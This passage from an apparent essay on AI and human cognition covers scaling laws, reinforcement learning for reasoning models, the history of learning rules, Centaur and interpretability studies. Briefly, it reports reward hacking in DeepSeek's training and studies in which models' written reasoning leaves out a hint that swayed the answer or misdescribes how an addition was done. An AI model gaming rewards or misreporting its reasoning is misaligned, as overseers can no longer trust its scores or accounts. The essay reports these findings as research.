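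Rapaport's reply is convincing. In their 2026 essay, Landgrebe and Smith argue that nobody could simulate a brain from the laws of physics, because this would require knowing the starting state of about 10<sup>26</sup> particles. That may well be true, but it matters only to someone who wants to copy a brain. The argument about changing situations has a similar weakness, because people also learn from the past without any guarantee that the future will resemble it. Landgrebe and Smith accept that language models have learned mostly correct grammar, which comes from the same complex system as the rest of human behavior. Non-ergodicity alone therefore can't determine which human abilities a machine can learn.

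## The view that machines should learn at scale without a theory of human thought

Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning (the study of programs that learn from rewards by trial and error), doesn't think anyone has to understand thinking before a machine can do it. The optimists of 1957 and most of their critics assumed otherwise. Sutton argues that researchers who build their ideas about thought into a machine usually hold it back, and that a machine that learns well enough doesn't need those ideas.

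### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from seventy years of AI research that general methods able to use more and more computation beat methods built on human knowledge, "and by a large margin." He gave four examples.

Most researchers in computer chess tried to capture what strong players understand about the game. The machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied mainly on massive search with special hardware, and the losing researchers complained that people don't play chess that way. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, once programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the American defense research agency, in the 1970s, programs that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical programs that did much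 more computation. In vision, programmers first told computers to look for edges and simple shapes, but neural networks that learned their own features did much better.

According to Sutton, built-in knowledge helped at first each time and pleased the researcher, but then progress levelled off, and the breakthrough came from a rival approach that used search or learning. He attributed this to the falling price of computation. Computers hardly get faster during a single project, so adding knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program. But if the price halves every two years, the same money buys 32 times as much computation after ten years and about 1,000 times as much after twenty. A program that can use the extra computation improves even if nobody learns anything new about chess or speech, while a program made of handwritten rules improves only as fast as people can write them.

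Sutton's argument also counts against the skeptics. He agrees with Dreyfus that nobody will manage to write down what a mind contains, because its contents are "tremendously, irredeemably complex." But he concludes that people should write only the learning procedure and let the machine find the rest.

In Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton recalled that researchers used to call search and learning "weak methods" because they use no special knowledge of a subject, and said that these methods had "totally won." Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver was a weak method in this sense, so Sutton's lesson counts against copying the steps of human thought much more than against general search.

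### Scaling laws

A year after Sutton described a historical pattern, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues measured something similar in language models. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), they trained networks with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a network learns. They measured each network's loss, which is lower when the network predicts text better. Doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95, as long as the network had enough data and training. The network's shape had only a slight effect, even when the ratio of its width to its depth varied by a factor of 40.

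*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, contains the best-known formula of this kind:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>*α*</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>*β*</sup>

Here *L* is the loss, *N* is the number of parameters, and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The other letters stand for constants that researchers estimate from many training runs. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the original estimates were wrong, partly because the fitting program had stopped too early. Their own estimates give

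*L* = 1.8172 + 482.01/*N*<sup>0.3478</sup> + 2085.43/*D*<sup>0.3658</sup>.

Hoffmann and colleagues' model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With these numbers, the second term is 0.0815 and the third is 0.0752, so the loss is about 1.974. With ten times the parameters and ten times the text, which takes about 100 times the computation, the two terms fall to 0.0366 and 0.0324, and the loss falls to 1.886. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. A loss of 1.974 corresponds to a typical probability of 13.9 percent, and 1.886 to 15.2 percent. Even an infinitely large model with unlimited text would reach only 16.2 percent, because people's next words are partly unpredictable.

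Even if a hundredfold increase in computation lowers a model's average loss only slightly, its abilities can improve a lot, because a model that already knows grammar and common facts has the most left to gain on difficult tokens, such as the answer to a sum. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, OpenAI increased training on text prediction a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4, which produced much of its progress. But the formula relating computation to loss doesn't predict which abilities will appear at a given loss. It gave companies a good reason to expect better text prediction, but a much weaker reason to expect human-level AI.

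### How the recipe has changed

Since 2024, much of the progress has come from adding reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check and more computation when the model answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model trained to work through a problem in writing before answering. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high school students, the earlier GPT-4o solved 12 percent of the problems on average and o1 solved 74 percent. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83 percent.

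The Chinese company DeepSeek published its own method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It started with a language model that had already trained on text, then repeated these steps:

1. Give the model a problem and have it write 16 solutions.
2. Reward each solution for a correct final answer and for following the required format, whatever the reasoning looks like.
3. Subtract the group's average reward from each solution's reward, and divide by the standard deviation.
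4. Adjust the network to make solutions with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely.

Suppose all 16 solutions have the right format and four have the right answer. The rewards for correctness average 0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.433, so each correct solution gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. With this training, the model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 percent to 77.9 percent. The model also wrote longer solutions, and increasingly checked its work and tried alternatives. Nobody had programmed these strategies, although the model had probably met many examples of them in its training text.

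The method works best in subjects like mathematics and programming, where, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, a computer can often check the outcome. For open-ended requests, DeepSeek trained another model to predict which answers people would prefer. Too much training on that model's scores led to reward hacking, in which scores rise without the answers improving.

The gains from reinforcement learning also follow a different curve. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of processor time and found that success rates rise slowly, then quickly, then level off. They could predict the later part of a long run from its early part. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that such forecasts are very reliable in mathematics for up to twice the computation, but less reliable in programming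 and planning.

The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that matching the gain from 100 times more computation at answer time would take about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that he had to read this figure off a chart with no numbers on its computation axis, and that better methods can change the slope. It also estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Ord's figure is too uncertain to show that progress will stall, but it is a reason not to use the smooth curves of 2020 to forecast gains from reinforcement learning, which is a different kind of training.

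### The perceptron and the 1986 revival

Psychologists developed many of the ideas behind learning machines, although Sutton's advice may sound like a plan to ignore psychology. These psychologists studied how animals and people learn, while Newell and Simon studied how people reason.

Rosenblatt published *The Perceptron* (1958) in *Psychological Review*, which also published Newell, Shaw and Simon's theory of problem solving that year. He sided with the British empiricists, who thought that knowledge comes from experience, and drew especially on the psychologist Donald Hebb and the economist Friedrich Hayek, who had both written about how the brain forms connections. Rosenblatt thought that a brain might store only a tendency to respond in a certain way, in the strength of its connections, and never a picture of what it has seen.

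Rosenblatt's perceptron had a grid of light sensors connected at random to a layer of "association" units. Each unit fired if the signals exciting it exceeded those inhibiting it by a set amount. The active units together determined which of several responses the machine gave. In the simplest version, units that had been active gained strength, so the same picture was more likely to get the same response next time. Rosenblatt analyzed the network with probability theory because he thought symbolic logic was poorly suited to a network whose exact wiring nobody knew.

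In 1969 Minsky and Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about the limits of these early neural networks. A simple perceptron cannot, for example, learn to answer "yes" only when exactly one of two lights is on. According to *Parallel Distributed Processing*, a set of course notes from Bowdoin College, interest in networks nearly died after that and revived in 1986 with the two-volume work of the same name.

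Researchers who wanted to explain the mind led the revival. In *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, the opening chapter of their book, McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton asked why people are smarter than machines. They wrote that their models appealed to them mainly for "psychological and computational reasons," and only secondarily because the models resembled the brain. One example is the phrase THE CAT, written so that the H and the A have the same ambiguous shape. Readers see an H in one word and an A in the other without noticing any difficulty. Each letter helps to identify the others, which looks like the circle Dreyfus found in the meanings of words. In a network, units for all the possible letters can be partly active at once, and they strengthen or weaken one another until one combination is the most active.

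They also argued that a network can learn as a by-product of processing, without anyone writing rules for it. Geoffrey Hinton, the third author, later became a leading figure in deep learning.

### From animal conditioning to temporal-difference learning

Reinforcement learning has an even closer link to psychology. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner (1972), in *A theory of Pavlovian conditioning*, proposed a rule for how an animal learns to expect food after a signal, such as a bell. The animal learns from surprise, the difference between what it gets and what it expected:

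*w* ← *w* + *ε*(*r* − *v*)

In this rule, *w* is the strength of the signal, *r* is the reward, and *v* is the reward the animal expects, which is the sum of the strengths of all the signals present. The learning rate *ε* determines how much each surprise counts. Suppose a dog hears a bell and gets food worth 1, and the learning rate is 0.5:

- **Trial 1:** The dog expects 0 and gets 1, so the bell's strength rises by 0.5 × 1 to 0.5.
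- **Trial 2:** It expects 0.5, so the strength rises by 0.5 × 0.5 to 0.75.
- **Trial 3:** It expects 0.75, so the strength rises by 0.5 × 0.25 to 0.875.

If the experimenter now adds a light to the bell, the dog is hardly surprised by the food, and the light gains only 0.0625, compared with the 0.5 it would have gained on its first trial alone. Real animals also learn little about a new signal when an old one already predicts the food, and a theory that only counts how often things occur together can't explain this. Siegel and Allan (1996), in *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model*, rank the model among the most influential in experimental psychology.

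The rule treats a trial as one event, so it has nothing to work with when a signal predicts only another signal. Sutton and Barto (1987), in *A Temporal-Difference Model of Classical Conditioning*, proposed a rule that also handles time. Barto (2007), in *Temporal difference learning*, explains that each prediction moves toward the next prediction, so the learner does not have to wait for the final outcome:

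*V*(*s*) ← *V*(*s*) + *α*[*r* + *γV*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)]

*V*(*s*) is the total reward the learner expects from situation *s*, *s*′ is the situation that follows, and *r* is any reward received on the way. The learning rate is *α*, and *γ* reduces the weight of later rewards. Suppose the dog hears a bell, then sees a light, then gets food worth 1. With *α* = 0.5 and *γ* = 1, the first three trials go like this:

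| Trial | Surprise when the light appears | New value of the bell | Surprise when the food arrives | New value of the light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 + 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 + 0 − 0.75 = 0.25 | 0.875 |

The light gains value exactly as the bell did under the older rule. The bell starts to gain value one trial later, because its value comes from the light's, and so value passes backward from the reward to the earliest sign of it. Sutton gave Patel the example of a chess player who captures a piece. The capture raises the player's estimated chance of winning, and that increase rewards the move that led to the capture, long before the game ends. Gerald Tesauro used this kind of learning in TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Sutton regards as the forerunner of AlphaGo.

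Psychology shares the credit with engineering. Sutton and Barto point out that two engineers, Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff, had already described the Rescorla-Wagner rule as a way to train networks. The rule's central idea, learning from the difference between actual and expected reward, is still in use. DeepSeek subtracted the average reward of 16 solutions from each solution's reward, so the average served as the expected reward and the model learned from the difference.

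### Is the lesson true in general?

Sutton chose his examples, and chess, Go, speech and vision all have fairly clear measures of success. The encyclopedia article *Bitter lesson* cites a study that found strong support for the lesson in twenty years of papers from a leading vision conference. The sample is much broader, but it comes from one of Sutton's four fields. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that computation and general methods keep winning and asks what range of problems this holds for.

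Events after 2019 provide a better test. Language models soon became far more capable with more data and computation, and Sutton had not expected networks to do so well with language. This is strong evidence for the lesson, because nobody could have selected the example in advance. Still, "in the long run" has no deadline, so a defender can always describe a lasting success of human knowledge as temporary. Sutton told Patel that the lesson is an observation about seventy years of history and need not apply to the next seventy.

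Another objection is that people still design the networks. Sutton acknowledged in his essay that vision networks use convolution, which applies the same small pattern detector to every part of an image. This builds in the knowledge that a cat is still a cat wherever it appears. Yet he also listed space and symmetries among the things that researchers should not build in. His examples therefore support building in less knowledge much more strongly than building in none.

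Design also matters in the newer kind of training. Khatri and colleagues raised the ceiling on their model's success rate from 0.52 to 0.61 by using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer. If their curves are right, extra computation alone could not have taken the old design above 0.52. But the improvement came from knowing how to train networks and required no theory of how people do mathematics. The objection shows that scaling needs skilled engineers, which Sutton can accept while still arguing against programming human thought into machines.

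Some people who helped make scaling work now think it is no longer enough. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, described roughly 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and expected another age of research to follow. That research would fit the lesson if it found better ways to use computation.

### Sutton's doubts about language models

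In 2025, Sutton told Patel that large language models were the wrong starting point, although many people had taken *The Bitter Lesson* as an argument for building ever larger ones. These models learn what a person would say in a given situation, whereas he wants machines that act and learn from what happens. He argued that a language model has no real goal, so nothing in ordinary conversation shows it whether it said the right thing. He also objected that it doesn't learn while in use, whereas every mammal learns during its normal life.

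This follows from the essay, though it may look like a change of mind. Sutton ended the essay by asking for machines that "can discover like we can," and he warned against machines that contain what people have already discovered. A language model uses huge amounts of computation, as he recommended, but gets most of its knowledge from human writing. He granted that this makes it hard to classify. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake language models eventually, which would be another instance of the lesson.

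According to the scaling formula, even an infinitely large network would have a loss of 1.892 if its training text stayed at Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, slightly worse than the 1.886 from increasing both text and parameters tenfold. The source of the data matters because the supply of human writing is limited, while a machine that acts in the world can keep producing new experience.

Patel replied that a language model could be the foundation for learning from experience. He argued that children imitate their elders, and that nobody could work out alone how to hunt seals in the Arctic. Sutton answered that imitation is a small addition to the trial and error people share with other animals, and that anyone who understood a squirrel would be "almost all the way there." He agreed that starting with human knowledge need not be harmful in principle, but said that in practice researchers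 always get locked into it.

His position therefore also depends on a disputable theory of psychology. People can prove theorems, which squirrels can't, and they owe much of their ability to what others have taught them.

The evidence from machines is mixed. AlphaGo Zero supports Sutton, since it did better without human games. But somebody wins every game of Go, even when both players move at random, so an untrained network gets useful feedback from the start. A network that produced random text would almost never solve a mathematics problem, and DeepSeek's method has nothing to reinforce if all 16 attempts at a problem earn the same reward. DeepSeek's model could learn because it had already been trained on enough human writing to get some answers right.

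On a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel compared human text to fossil fuels, which are finite but were not a dead end for civilization. He expected language models to reach AGI first and then build successors that learn the way Sutton has in mind.

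## Does a capable machine have to think as people do?

Sutton and Patel disagreed about what a machine should learn from, but neither thought that its builders first had to understand human thought. On Sutton's view, a capable machine need not work as people do. Newell and Simon, by contrast, held that symbol processing is necessary for general intelligence. If they are right, any machine with the full range of human abilities will work as people do, at least in its basic operations. Allen and Greaves expected that nobody would build such a machine without a science of cognition.

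McCarthy's remark that the nature of a problem matters more than who is solving it suggests a middle position, in which people and machines would resemble each other where a problem can be solved in only one way and could differ elsewhere. Van Rooij and colleagues expect any resemblance to be superficial, and expect careful testing to show this.

### Deep Blue and the chess master's memory

In May 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in a six-game chess match. It could examine about 200 million positions per second, or 36 billion in three minutes, whereas people seem to consider well under 100 before choosing a move.

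Simon had helped to discover how people manage with so few. In 1973 he and William Chase showed a chess master, a strong amateur and a beginner positions from real games for five seconds each, then asked them to rebuild the positions from memory. The master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur 8 and the beginner 4. When the pieces were placed at random, the master did no better than the beginner, so the master's advantage wasn't a better general memory. Chase and Simon concluded that masters see a board as a few familiar groups of pieces, such as a castled king behind its pawns, and learn tens of thousands of these groups over years of play. They suggested that a familiar group also brings a plausible move to mind, much as the "if" part of a production triggers the "then" part. That could explain what Dreyfus had described as the board drawing a player's attention to an undefended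 rook.

Deep Blue played without this kind of memory. Its builders gave it much human chess knowledge, including a library of openings and a scoring formula with about 8,000 features, but it chose its moves by searching on a scale no person could attempt. A machine therefore doesn't have to think as people do to play chess at the highest level. Deep Blue does not refute Newell and Simon's hypothesis, since they could still describe it as a symbol system that used heuristic search, but it shows that systems with little else in common can fit that description.

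Later programs moved partway toward the human method. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, which had learned to judge positions by playing against itself, beat a leading conventional program. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second, still far more than a person does, while its opponent examined 70 million. Both AlphaZero and the human master look ahead, as McCarthy expected, and both save effort by recognizing promising positions, but chess evidently doesn't require any particular mixture of search and recognition.

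### Centaur

Deep Blue's builders wanted to beat Kasparov, not to explain how he thought. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) wanted a single model of human behavior across many tasks, close to what Newell had asked for in 1972. They collected data from 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices, and rewrote each experiment as ordinary text. In one experiment, a person learns which trees grow best in each of two gardens. The text describes each tree, which key the person pressed to accept or reject it, and how many points they received.

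Binz and colleagues then trained Llama, a language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, to predict the key presses. They left the original parameters unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15 percent of the total. Training took about five days on one processor. They called the resulting model Centaur.

They tested it on a tenth of the participants, whom they had held back from training, and on experiments that differed from those in the training data. The table gives their results, converted to the typical probability that each model assigned to the choice a person made. The specialized models are psychologists' existing theories of particular tasks.

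| Test | Centaur | Llama before the extra training | Specialized model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| A familiar task with a new story, about magic carpets | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| A choice among three options instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, a subject absent from the training data | 19% | 15% | none |

Centaur beat the specialized models in all but one of the familiar experiments. In another test, Binz and colleagues had it complete whole tasks based on its own earlier choices instead of a person's. In a game about when to explore an unfamiliar option, it earned 54.1 points on average, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored about as much as people do when they are uncertain. Matching people over a whole task is stronger evidence than predicting one choice at a time, because errors can build up.

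Critics mostly accept that Centaur predicts choices well, but deny that this makes it a model of the mind. Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people usually remember about seven. According to Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, he could also prompt it to "respond" within a millisecond. Sutherland had told Lighthill that a model of human memory must have human limits, and by that standard Centaur fails on short-term memory. These results also cast doubt on the claim that it can simulate people in any experiment that can be described in words.

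Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur understood the experiments. They chose the four tasks where it fitted people's behavior best and either removed the instructions or replaced them with an instruction to always choose J. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialized models on all four tasks. When Liu and Ding removed everything except the previous choices, it still outperformed those models on two.

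The order to choose J is a weaker test than it looks. If a text begins with this order and then shows somebody pressing other keys, that person is ignoring the order, and a good predictor would expect them to keep ignoring it. A participant in the experiment would simply press J. *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) applies this distinction between predicting a participant and being one to all 160 experiments. It argues that Centaur's task is always to continue a story about somebody else, so it has performed one task, not 160.

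The test that gave Centaur only the previous choices is more damaging. People may tend to repeat or alternate their key presses whatever the task, and a model can use such habits without representing how anyone learns or decides. Centaur did use the other information, since it predicted better with the full text on every task. But its lead over the specialized models can't come entirely from capturing the mental process that those models describe.

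*Not Even Wrong* (2025) goes further and argues that Centaur cannot lead to a unified theory of cognition, because it proposes no mechanism. That seems too strong. Psychologists can use a good predictor to find regularities their theories have missed, and Binz and colleagues include a case study of this use. The psychologists would still have to find the mechanism themselves. Centaur is a single model of many tasks, as Newell wanted, but it does not provide the account of mental control he wanted from such a model.

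### What takes people and machines longer

Reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 allow a more direct comparison because they write out their intermediate steps. Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and their colleagues at MIT gave people and models the same set of problems, which covered seven types. They timed the people to the millisecond and counted the tokens in the models' reasoning, according to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*. Arithmetic took the least effort for both, and Chollet's ARC puzzles, which use patterns in colored grids, took the most.

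Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, report correlations between the length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and people's times, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The correlation averaged 0.57 within a kind of problem, so the length of the reasoning accounts for about a third of the variation in people's times. Across the seven kinds it was 0.97, but that figure rests on only seven points, and a grid puzzle is obviously more work than a sum.

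Nobody had designed the models to match people. "People who build these models don't care if they do it like humans," Fedorenko said. McCarthy's view would predict this, and another result that Hu and Wang cite also fits it. Engineers often train a smaller model to imitate a larger one's written reasoning. The smaller models still write at length, but the average correlation with human times falls from 0.64 to 0.34. The resemblance apparently comes from training a model to get answers right, and copying the written reasoning preserves only part of it.

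The finding drew quick objections. One group of critics found that a setting meant to make a model try harder hardly changed its accuracy on five of six tasks, and that the model wrote a lot even about 2 + 2. They suspected that it had merely learned to be wordy. Hu and Wang replied partly with evidence from arithmetic. Having to carry slows people significantly on sums written in digits, but not on sums written in words. The larger of the two models they tested showed the same pattern, which general wordiness would not explain.

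In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, Arthur (2026) asked 120 people and seven reasoning models to choose the better of two explanations for a short story. In one story, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they had to make it seem like part of the act." The possible explanations were that Alec jumped up in front of everyone or that his phone rang during a performance. Longer problems took people more time, so Arthur removed the effect of length to avoid confusing it with difficulty. The remaining correlations between human and model effort ranged from 0.23 to 0.55. DeepSeek-V3, which has no special training in reasoning, had a correlation of 0.20, which was not reliably different from that of its reasoning counterpart.

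People and models also went wrong on the same stories. People chose the official answer 82.5 percent of the time when DeepSeek-R1 did, but only 47.8 percent of the time when it did not. Arthur takes this as a sign that the models reason about the stories. The evidence is weaker than it seems. With two options, 47.8 percent is slightly worse than guessing, so some of those stories may have a doubtful official answer, which two quite different thinkers could reject for the same good reason.

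Separate attempts at the same problem show the clearest difference between people and models. Han-yu Wang's *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) reanalyzed data from the MIT group and others. ARC puzzles that took people longer also tended to take models longer. But people's successful attempts at a given puzzle lasted about 27 percent longer than their failed ones, while for the models as a group the failed attempts were longer. Some people stopped after making a few changes to the grid, whereas the models kept writing and used more phrases such as "wait" and "actually" when they were going wrong.

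Simon would have recognized the human pattern, since he had given his imagined system impatience and discouragement as reasons to abandon a goal. Participants also have other things to do with their time, and models do not, so the difference may concern the value of time more than the method of reasoning. The evidence is limited because each model tried each puzzle only once, so Han-yu Wang had to compare different models' attempts. The results were also mixed on a task about relations between things. Still, the average times had completely hidden this difference in how people and models respond to problems that both find hard.

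### Mistakes people do not make

Mistakes can reveal more about a method than correct answers do, because different methods go wrong in different ways. Children adding on paper sometimes forget to carry, but *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) describes a different mistake in four language models that write out a sum directly, from left to right. When choosing a digit, the models use only the next column to predict whether there will be a carry.

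The model gets the hundreds digit of 147 + 255 wrong because it works from the left and checks only one column ahead for a carry. In the hundreds column, 1 + 2 makes 3, and in the next column 4 + 5 makes 9, which produces no carry, so the model writes 3. But 7 + 5 makes 12, and the carry turns the 9 into 10, which produces another carry and makes the answer 402. Someone adding on paper starts from the right and can't make this mistake, though a person adding aloud from the left might.

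Models can also lose mistakes that people go on making, as *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models but disappeared in ChatGPT* reports. In a familiar example of such a bias, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Asked the price of the ball, many people quickly say 10 cents, but the answer is 5. If a model stops giving the tempting answer as it improves, it becomes more capable but less like a person, which is progress for human-level AI and a step backward for human-like AI. Anyone who wants a faithful model of human thinking has to put the mistakes back, as Lake and Baroni did with their network.

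### Written reasoning as a think-aloud protocol

A model's written reasoning looks very much like Newell and Simon's think-aloud protocols. Both raise the question of whether the words reflect the process that produced the answer, but with a model, researchers can inspect its internals to check.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined the inner workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic. They built a more readable substitute for parts of the network from 30 million "features," many of which respond to a recognizable idea. They traced how the features influenced one another, then changed some of them in the original model to see whether its answers changed as expected.

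When Claude added 36 and 59, it used two paths at once. One estimated that the sum was near 92. The other worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, Claude replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Schoolchildren learn to add this way, and people explain addition this way in the text that the model learned from, but the model had not used this method.

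The same feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a list of references, the model used it to work out that volume 36 of a journal must date from 1995. When the researchers substituted a feature for adding a 9 and a 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. This is strong evidence that the feature is part of how the model adds, and not just a label the researchers applied. They caution that their method gives a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their examples from the successes. Other models may add differently. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix and add them in a way somewhat like turning the hand of a clock.

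Claude gave its false report after answering, so the report was closer to what Newell and Simon called introspection than to a failed think-aloud protocol. Introspection is often wrong in people too. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments in which people confidently gave reasons for their behavior that could not have been the real ones.

Reasoning written before the answer is a closer match, but it can also be incomplete. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions, sometimes with a hint about the answer, and looked at the cases where the hint changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent. In the rest, the written reasoning left out one of the causes of the answer.

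The written reasoning may also include steps that don't help produce the answer. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that the model often checks itself several times after reaching the correct answer. De Varda told MIT News that written reasoning often contains errors or nonsense even when the final answer is right, and he suspects that the real computation doesn't happen in language. Arthur cites an experiment in which meaningless filler worked as well as written reasoning on some tasks, presumably because it gave the network more steps to compute.

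The written text can still be useful. When a model writes "carry the 1" in the middle of a long sum and then uses that note to work out the next digit, the note is part of the process, just as it is for a child with a pencil. The model may follow a human method on the page while producing each token by a method no person uses. Hu and Wang report that de Varda and his colleagues defend the use of written reasoning on similar grounds, because people's verbal protocols don't show their thinking transparently either. Newell and Simon's protocols had the further weakness that nobody could inspect the process that produced them.

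### Telling shared process from shared output

Several successes count against the claim that a capable machine must copy human thinking. Machines play chess and add numbers without doing so, and people learned to build language models without first working out how people use language. Many AI researchers nevertheless expect to need explicit symbols. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, surveyed its members and others for a report on the future of AI research. AAAI (2025) found that 61.8 percent of those who answered thought symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of what human-level reasoning requires. This is an opinion about engineering, not evidence about minds, and only a little over half of the 475 respondents chose to answer questions on reasoning.

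The same report has a chapter on AI and cognitive science, with contributions from Laird, one of Soar's builders. In its survey on robots and other machines with bodies, 80 percent of respondents thought it helpful to learn from psychology, neuroscience or philosophy. Ideas from these fields can be helpful without being necessary, as the psychology of animal learning was for Sutton.

Newell and Simon's hypothesis survives in a weaker form. Lindsey and colleagues had Claude complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found that features for Texas were active between "Dallas" and "Austin," although the prompt didn't mention Texas. When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento." The network therefore has a representation of Texas that affects its answer, which comes close to Newell and Simon's definition of a symbol. But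 a direct path from Dallas to Austin was also active. Nor did anyone program the symbol or a rule for using it. If learned structures like this count as symbols, the hypothesis may still be true, but it gives no reason to build a machine from hand-coded symbols.

McCarthy's view has the best support so far, but it leaves open how people and reasoning models each solve hard problems.

To find out whether a person and a model share a process, researchers would have to interfere with it in both. Addition would be a good place to start, because both can answer 95 to 36 + 59 even if their methods differ. A person who adds by columns has to remember the carry. If the experimenter makes that harder, for example by having the person hold a list of letters in mind, some answers should come out ten too low, such as 85. The same distraction should cause far fewer errors on 32 + 45, which has no carry.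 If a model instead combines a rough estimate with a last digit, raising the estimate by ten should raise both answers by ten, to 105 and 87, even though only the first sum has a carry.

The researchers would need to write down these predictions before the experiment and test them on sums they had not used to find the features. If interfering with a carry in the model also spoiled only the sums that require carrying, and produced the same wrong answers as in people, that would be good evidence that the model and people add in the same way. If the model's mistakes followed the other pattern, it would share only correct answers with people, however closely its written explanation matched a schoolbook.

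## Have machines done what skeptics said they could not?

Correct answers can't prove that a machine thinks as people do, but they can refute someone who said no machine could give them. Dreyfus made the most claims of that kind. His 1965 forecast covered four whole areas of activity, and he expected digital computers to make little or no progress in two of them. Other researchers proposed single tests that they expected to be hard for machines. Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed one for common sense in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), and the AI researcher François Chollet proposed one for solving unfamiliar puzzles in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019).

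| Who and when | Ability in doubt | What happened | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar-Hillel, 1960 | Telling a playpen from a writing pen by context | Language models do this routinely | Early 2020s |
| Neisser, 1963 | Growing through one's own thinking | Mostly not done; models ordinarily stop learning after training | – |
| Dreyfus, 1965 | Chess at the highest level | Deep Blue beat the world champion | 1997 |
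| Dreyfus, 1965 | Go | AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol | 2016 |
| Dreyfus, 1965 | Recognizing varied patterns | A neural network made fewer errors than a trained person at sorting photographs | 2015 |
| Dreyfus, 1965 | Translating everyday language | Neural networks made translation good enough for daily use, and language models then improved it | From 2016 |
| Dreyfus, 1965 | Riddles and other games without definite rules | Language models solve ordinary riddles, and one mastered games whose rules nobody had told it | 2020s |
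| Dreyfus, 1965 | Proving hard theorems | Claude and a mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis | 2026 |
| Dreyfus, 1967 | Ping-pong | A robot beat beginners and about half the intermediate players it met, but no advanced ones | 2024 |
| Levesque and colleagues, 2012 | Resolving pronouns by common sense | Programs got more than 90 percent right | 2019 |
| Lake and colleagues, 2016 | Learning *Frostbite* from scratch in two hours | Not done in the published comparisons | – |
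| Chollet, 2019 | The first set of ARC puzzles | OpenAI's o3 solved 76 to 88 percent | 2024 |

Machines have done most of these things. Deep Blue is the only machine in the table that relied mainly on search and handwritten knowledge. The other successful machines learned much of what they needed, which fits Dreyfus's doubts about rules, but all of the successful machines, including Deep Blue, ran on digital computers.

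### A hard theorem

Dreyfus thought that a machine could help with difficult proofs only under a person's guidance.

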